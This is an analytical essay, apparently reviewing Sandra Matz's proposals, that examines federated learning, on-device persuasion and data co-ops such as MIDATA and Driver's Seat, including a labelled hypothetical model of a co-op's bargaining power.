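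Apple's solution is Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that it says process each request without storing the data or letting Apple see it. Outside experts can check this promise. This may protect people well, but the data no longer stays on the phone.

### What people still have to trust

Matz writes that federated learning replaces the need for trust with a system that is "inherently trustworthy", but McMahan and colleagues say people still need to trust the server to some extent. The company also writes the software on the device and chooses the model, what it is trained to predict and how much noise to add.

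The podcaster Guy Kawasaki asked Matz how users would know that Apple was still only sending them the model if its next chief executive had a different attitude. Matz replied that any change would be public. She added that she worries most about data a company has already collected, because a new chief executive could go back through it.

Her point about old data is the best argument for federated learning. A company cannot search ten years of records that it never had, and a thief cannot steal them from its servers. A prosecutor would have to get the data from people's phones instead of sending the company a single demand. But the records may still be on the phones, and a hostile chief executive could issue a software update that uploads them, so it matters how long phones keep them. The system that Paulik and colleagues describe lets apps delete old records automatically and limit how many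 they store.

It is less clear that people would find out about a change. Apple said in a 2019 statement that customers became concerned after "recent reports" that people were listening to Siri recordings, so at least some customers had not known. Apple's federated system lets people inspect what their phones have sent, which makes secret changes harder, but someone still has to look and understand what a list of model parameters might reveal.

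Federated learning reduces how much people have to trust a company, especially with past data, but they still have to trust its software. This is one reason it matters who runs the system, and why Matz expects data co-ops to be early adopters.

### Persuasion without collection

Federated learning mostly limits data collection, whereas Matz's earlier work with Appel and Kosinski emphasised how data is used. A phone could still be used to profile its owner and try to influence her without her data leaving the device.

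Phones already profile their users. Siri Suggestions uses a person's browsing history, emails, messages and photos to suggest, for example, whom to share a picture with. Apple says this happens on the device, and most people would probably find it harmless.

A company can also use federated learning to change people's behaviour. Paulik and colleagues tuned how Apple's Stocks app selected news headlines, using reading records that stayed on people's phones. In live tests, one set of adjustments raised daily article views by 1.98%. Another raised views by 1.87% and time spent in the app by 0.90%. These effects are small, and reading more news is hardly harmful, but Apple achieved them without collecting anyone's reading history.

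A retailer could run Matz's beauty campaign in the same way. Its app would download a model that infers from a woman's messages whether she is extraverted, and show her the matching advert. The phone would send back an update based on whether she bought anything, which would make the next round of adverts more persuasive. The retailer would not need to learn her personality. But it could train its model on private messages she would never have agreed to upload, and a regulator might find no central record of who saw which advert.

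Matz could reply that she has never objected to psychological targeting itself, and that a profile is safer on a phone than on a company's server. A lender could not buy it from the retailer, for example. That benefit is real, but it does little for someone whose phone is used to infer that she is distressed and to sell her something at that moment. Protecting her would take a rule about what models may be used to infer and what they may be used to get people to do. Matz's proposed ban on psychological targeting in political campaigns is such a rule, provided it also covers targeting that happens entirely on a voter's phone.

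## Data co-ops: pooling data and bargaining power

Rules can limit what companies do with people's data, but somebody still has to run the systems that put the data to good use. Matz would like people to run some of these systems together. In the German village where she grew up, most families had vineyards too small to make wine from, so they took their grapes to a winemakers' co-op, which made wine or sold the grapes to larger wineries. The grapes were worth more together than separately, and the co-op could pay for equipment and experts that no single family could afford.

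A data co-op would do the same for personal data. Its members own and govern the co-op, which pools and manages their data for their benefit. Members don't have to be neighbours, as long as they want to use the data for the same purpose.

### How a co-op would work

Matz became pregnant as she started writing *Mindmasters*, and she found that much of the advice she received was contradictory. Some people told her that sushi might harm the baby and others said it was fine. In Matz's main example, expectant mothers around the world form a co-op to replace the guessing with data:

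1. Each woman chooses what to share, such as her genetic data, her health records and readings from wearable devices.
2. The co-op pools the data and looks for risk factors, taking into account things like age, family support and local air pollution.
3. Members receive predictions about their own pregnancies, and advice on problems such as morning sickness.
4. Members govern the co-op, so they have a say in what it does with the data.
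5. A fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the members' best interests, binds the co-op even on questions that never come to a vote.

The co-op can hire experts, so members don't need the knowledge or time to manage the data themselves.

Matz claims that co-ops let members learn things they could not learn from their own data alone, and give them power over large companies. The first benefit does not depend on the second, since a co-op of patients can learn about a disease even if no company knows the co-op exists.

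The case that pooling data improves knowledge is strong for rare diseases, where any one hospital may see only a few patients. It is harder to make for whether pregnant women should give up sushi, which is a question about causes. Matz said on Guy Kawasaki's podcast that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows what causes the pattern, but that causes matter when choosing how to intervene. Women who eat sushi while pregnant may differ from those who avoid it in age, income or general health, and a bigger pool of data does not remove those differences. A co-op may also have too few cases to study. If a complication affects one pregnancy in 1,000, a co-op of 10,000 women would have about ten cases.

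### Co-ops and trusts

Matz writes that members own both data co-ops and data trusts, and that both have fiduciary responsibilities. But in a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of beneficiaries, who need not own or run anything. According to UNDP's *Individual collective and intermediated three roads to data empowerment*, some people prefer this arrangement because they doubt that a group can make choices that serve every member and would rather have an independent third party decide.

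Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) compare data co-ops with data trusts in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, written for the Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to the large technology companies. Trusts have legal safeguards that co-ops lack by default, but beneficiaries may get little say in decisions. A co-op therefore needs to write a duty to its members into its rules, unless the law imposes one. It could also act as the trustee itself, which would combine a trustee's duty to members with members' votes.

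Even then, the duty would protect only members. Matz also gives the example of a co-op of teachers who pool data on their classrooms and their students' performance to find out which teaching methods work. The teachers would be the members, but much of the data would be about their students.

### Would 20 million allies be enough?

Matz writes that the big players would have to take people with "20 million allies" seriously. She gave Kawasaki a more specific example, in which ten million users threaten to leave Facebook unless it adopts something like federated learning.

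How seriously a company takes the threat depends on what it would lose. Here is a made-up example, with numbers that come neither from Matz nor from any real company. A company has 100 million users, and the yearly value of the data from n users is:

V(n) = $10bn × (1 − e^(−n/20m))

Under this formula, each additional user's data is worth less than the previous user's, because the company has already learned most of the patterns from other users. The data of all 100 million users is worth $9.93 billion, or about $99 per user.

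| Users who withdraw | Company's yearly loss | Share of the data's value | Loss per person who withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.37 | almost nothing | $3.37 |
| 20 million | $116 million | 1.2% | $5.79 |
| 50 million | $753 million | 7.6% | $15.07 |
| 80 million | $3.61 billion | 36.4% | $45.14 |

Matz is right that people have more power together. If the 20 million members leave together, the company loses 72% more per member than if one leaves alone. But it still keeps almost 99% of the value, so it might prefer losing the data to rebuilding its systems.

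The threat is stronger if members stop using the service, as in the Facebook example. If each user also brings in $50 a year from advertising, the company loses another $1 billion, almost nine times the value of the lost data. But members who leave also lose a way to reach friends who stay. Matz told Kawasaki that she mostly uses WhatsApp instead of the more private Signal because few of her friends are on Signal. A co-op would make leaving easier if it persuaded whole groups of friends to move at once, but not if its 20 million members were strangers to one another.

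Rare data also gives members more power, because a company can't easily replace it. For the same reason, data that is nearly worthless to one company may be valuable to another. In the example, the 20 million members' data would be worth $6.3 billion a year to a competitor that had none, about 55 times what the original company would lose. So a co-op might do better by threatening to take its data to a rival.

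The comparison with wine fails when a company can infer what members withhold. A winery cannot make wine from grapes it never received, but a company can use what it learns from the remaining 80 million users to make predictions about the 20 million who left, as long as it can still get a few facts about them. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that one person's data reveals something about other people.

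In *Too Much Data*, Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors model the effect on prices. A person whose information has already leaked through other people's data has less reason to protect her own, so she will accept less for it. As a result, data is cheap and people share too much of it. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan similarly find in *The Economics of Social Data* that the externality can make it cheaper for a data broker to buy people's information. Both papers are theoretical, so they do not measure how strong the effect would be for a company like Facebook. But they suggest that a company could undermine a co-op by paying some members to share their data again, which would give the rest less reason to hold out.

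Nicole and colleagues argue instead that people should decide together whether to share data, because one person's choice affects others. This is a good reason for collective control, but a co-op can take account of everyone affected only if they all belong to it.

### MIDATA

Matz's favourite real example is MIDATA, a Swiss health data co-op that researchers from ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences helped to found in 2015. Gille and Vayena's *How Private Individuals Maintain Privacy and Govern Their Own Health Data Cooperative* gives the fullest account of how it works. They studied its statutes and interviewed one of its founders, so they provide evidence mostly about its design and little about how members behave.

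MIDATA works a bit like a bank. People open an account and deposit copies of their health data, which only they can read. Researchers who want to use the data submit a proposal to an ethics committee. If the committee approves it, each account holder decides whether to release her data to that project.

Anyone living in Switzerland can open an account, but account holders must become members to vote. Membership cost 40 Swiss francs when Gille and Vayena wrote. Members meet in a general assembly, which elects the management, the auditor and the ethics committee. It can also change the statutes or close the co-op.

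One early project, the app Ally Science, collected users' pollen allergy symptoms and locations. By July 2018 it had 8,100 registered users, who needed a MIDATA account to use it. They may well have joined for the allergy app rather than for a say in how MIDATA is run, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for collective governance. Datasphere Observatory also lists Corona Science, which gathered citizen-reported data.

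Matz told Kawasaki that people with multiple sclerosis own their data together with healthy volunteers, and that the co-op works with patients' doctors to suggest promising treatments. Gille and Vayena describe a more modest project, a research study in which patients use an app to record changes in their neurological condition. MIDATA also gives each person control of her own account, which is different from owning the data jointly.

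MIDATA differs from Matz's proposals in two other ways. She suggests that some co-ops could help members make money from their data, whereas MIDATA's *My Data* compares the co-op to blood donation and argues that it works best without financial incentives. MIDATA's statutes let outside organisations pay it for using data, but the money goes back into the co-op's work. Although Matz expects co-ops to be early adopters of federated learning, MIDATA keeps encrypted data on its own servers in Switzerland.

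Under May 2026, MIDATA also lists Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski's *Paradox of data commons*, a study of several health data organisations, and quotes this sentence from it: "Undoubtedly, Midata's model empowers the people involved the most." That is plausible, since few organisations let people vote on who reviews requests for their data. But people who can vote don't necessarily do so, and MIDATA naturally picked a flattering line.

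### Driver's Seat and the problem of money

Driver's Seat tried to earn an income from its members' data. According to the DRK Foundation, it began in 2019 as a co-op owned by ride-hail and delivery drivers. Its free app showed drivers how to earn more, and the co-op sold their combined data to local and state governments. The Rockefeller Foundation also gave it charitable support.

By March 2024, the co-op's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory listed two challenges, finding funding and competing for market share. The app has since moved to Princeton University and is listed in the app store as *WAO Driver's Seat*. In the listing, the Worker's Algorithm Observatory promises to keep the app free and invites drivers to contribute data to research. Former co-op users have to create new accounts, and the listing doesn't mention ownership or votes. So the app appears to have continued without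 the co-op. The directory entry suggests that money was part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the app moved.

FairFare, another of the observatory's tools, offers a different way to gain bargaining power. Drivers agree to share records from their ride-hail accounts, and Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* describes how a Colorado drivers' union uses the combined figures to press for more openness about pay. The companies already have this data and lose nothing when drivers share it, but the union gains evidence about pay that it can use without having 20 million members.

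Other organisations have also struggled to raise money. The OA Book Usage Data Trust, set up to share data on how people use open-access books, raised only €10,000 in the first five months of a funding campaign. Its board voted to wind up its brand and governance by the end of April 2026, according to the *OAEBUDT Partner Update*.

Nicole and colleagues suggest that co-ops could raise money by partnering with other organisations. A nonprofit could collect donations for a co-op, or a company with outside investors could work alongside a co-op of its users. They admit the company may keep all the power, leaving the co-op a "dependent shell". Investors also usually want to sell their stake at a profit within a few years, which fits badly with permanent ownership by members.

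One of their case studies, User Cooperative, is developing a web browser and plans to divide its profits among members according to how much each one clicks, including on adverts. Members will not be able to vote until there are 1.5 million of them and the co-op has taken in $15 million in total. At those thresholds, it would have earned only $10 per member, before costs.

Paying by the click also rewards people for producing more data. Purtova and van Maanen (2022) argue in *Thinking of data as an economic good* that treating data this way inevitably leads to more data production and fails to achieve other social goals. That is a serious objection to Matz's paid version of the co-op, since she wants companies to hold less data. MIDATA largely avoids it by not paying people.

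### What European law allows

The EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023, recognises data co-ops as a type of data intermediary. The co-ops can advise members, help them exercise their rights and negotiate terms with organisations that want their data. Intermediaries must notify a national authority and may not use the data for their own purposes. Those that serve individuals must act in those people's best interests, which comes close to the fiduciary duty Matz wants.

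The Act fits the bargaining co-op better than the pregnancy co-op. It is written for intermediaries that pass data between people and the organisations that use it, while the pregnancy co-op would analyse the data itself. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would move the rules into another law, the Data Act, and make registration voluntary. The EU has not yet adopted that proposal, so the existing rules still apply.

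### Size, votes and security

A co-op needs many members to bargain with a large company, but each member has less control as it grows. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of data co-ops, along with the cost of setting them up and running them. In a co-op of 20 million, one vote is very unlikely to change anything, so members have as little reason to study the issues as to read a privacy notice.

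Nicole and colleagues reply that co-ops can stay small and join forces. More than 900 co-ops supply electricity to rural America, covering over half the country's land. The comparison is encouraging, but the electricity co-ops had federal loans and served places that private companies had neglected, whereas a data co-op has to compete with free services people already use. Joining forces can also be difficult. Nicole and colleagues acknowledge that legal and technical obstacles make it hard to share data among the country's credit unions, which are about 4,500 co-ops with over 142 million members in total.

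Some credit unions formed a data exchange in 2023 to get round these obstacles. It removes identifying details, pools the records and can sell access to approved outsiders, such as retailers and investors. Its board consists entirely of credit union leaders, and ordinary members can influence it only through their own credit union. A federation can therefore solve the problem of size, but in doing so it can move decisions further from the people whose data it pools.

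To keep members involved, *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonca, DiMarzo and Abdennadher, 2025) recommends training, as well as dashboards that show how the co-op uses data and how votes turned out. These would help members who already want to take part, but may do less for someone who only wanted an allergy app.

A co-op also creates a new store of sensitive data that thieves could target. Nicole and colleagues address this risk only through their case studies. For example, the credit unions remove identifying details, and an artists' co-op keeps encrypted copies on its members' own drives. Encryption protects data while the co-op holds it, but not after an approved researcher receives it. In April 2026, data without names attached, about participants in a large health research project called UK Biobank, reportedly appeared on commercial websites overseas.

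In the United States, a prosecutor investigating an abortion could seek the pregnancy co-op's records, which would reveal more than search histories or location data. A fiduciary duty would not let the co-op ignore a court order. Even at MIDATA, law enforcement can override an account holder's exclusive access to her data. Federated learning would reduce this risk by leaving the records on members' phones, so the pregnancy co-op needs it much more than Netflix does.

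### One decision instead of many

Joining a co-op could repeat the problem with consent forms. New members would have to judge its rules and security before they knew what their data might reveal, and they might skim the rules like any other terms. But they would not have to foresee everything that could be inferred from their data. They would need to know whether the co-op's decision-makers had to act in members' interests, and whether members could replace them. Patients rely on doctors in much the same way, without studying medicine.

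This only works if members can enforce the duty. A patient can often tell that an operation went wrong, but someone who is refused a loan may never find out that the lender used data from her co-op.

MIDATA asks account holders to decide on each project separately instead of making one decision that covers everything. The ethics committee rejects bad proposals first, so people get fewer and better requests than they do online. But they still have to decide on each one. Gille and Vayena doubt that informed consent gives people a meaningful choice over large amounts of data, and want someone to keep monitoring how researchers use the data after a project is approved. European law also keeps individuals involved, because a co-op can negotiate for its members but they cannot sign away their GDPR rights.

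A co-op could reduce the number of requests by letting members approve in advance a type of use, such as university research on multiple sclerosis, and holding a vote before allowing a new type. Members would also need to know what happens to their data if the co-op closes or someone else takes it over. Matz's warning that data outlasts the people in charge applies to co-ops as well as companies, so the rules should require a closing co-op to delete its data or ask each member before passing it on.
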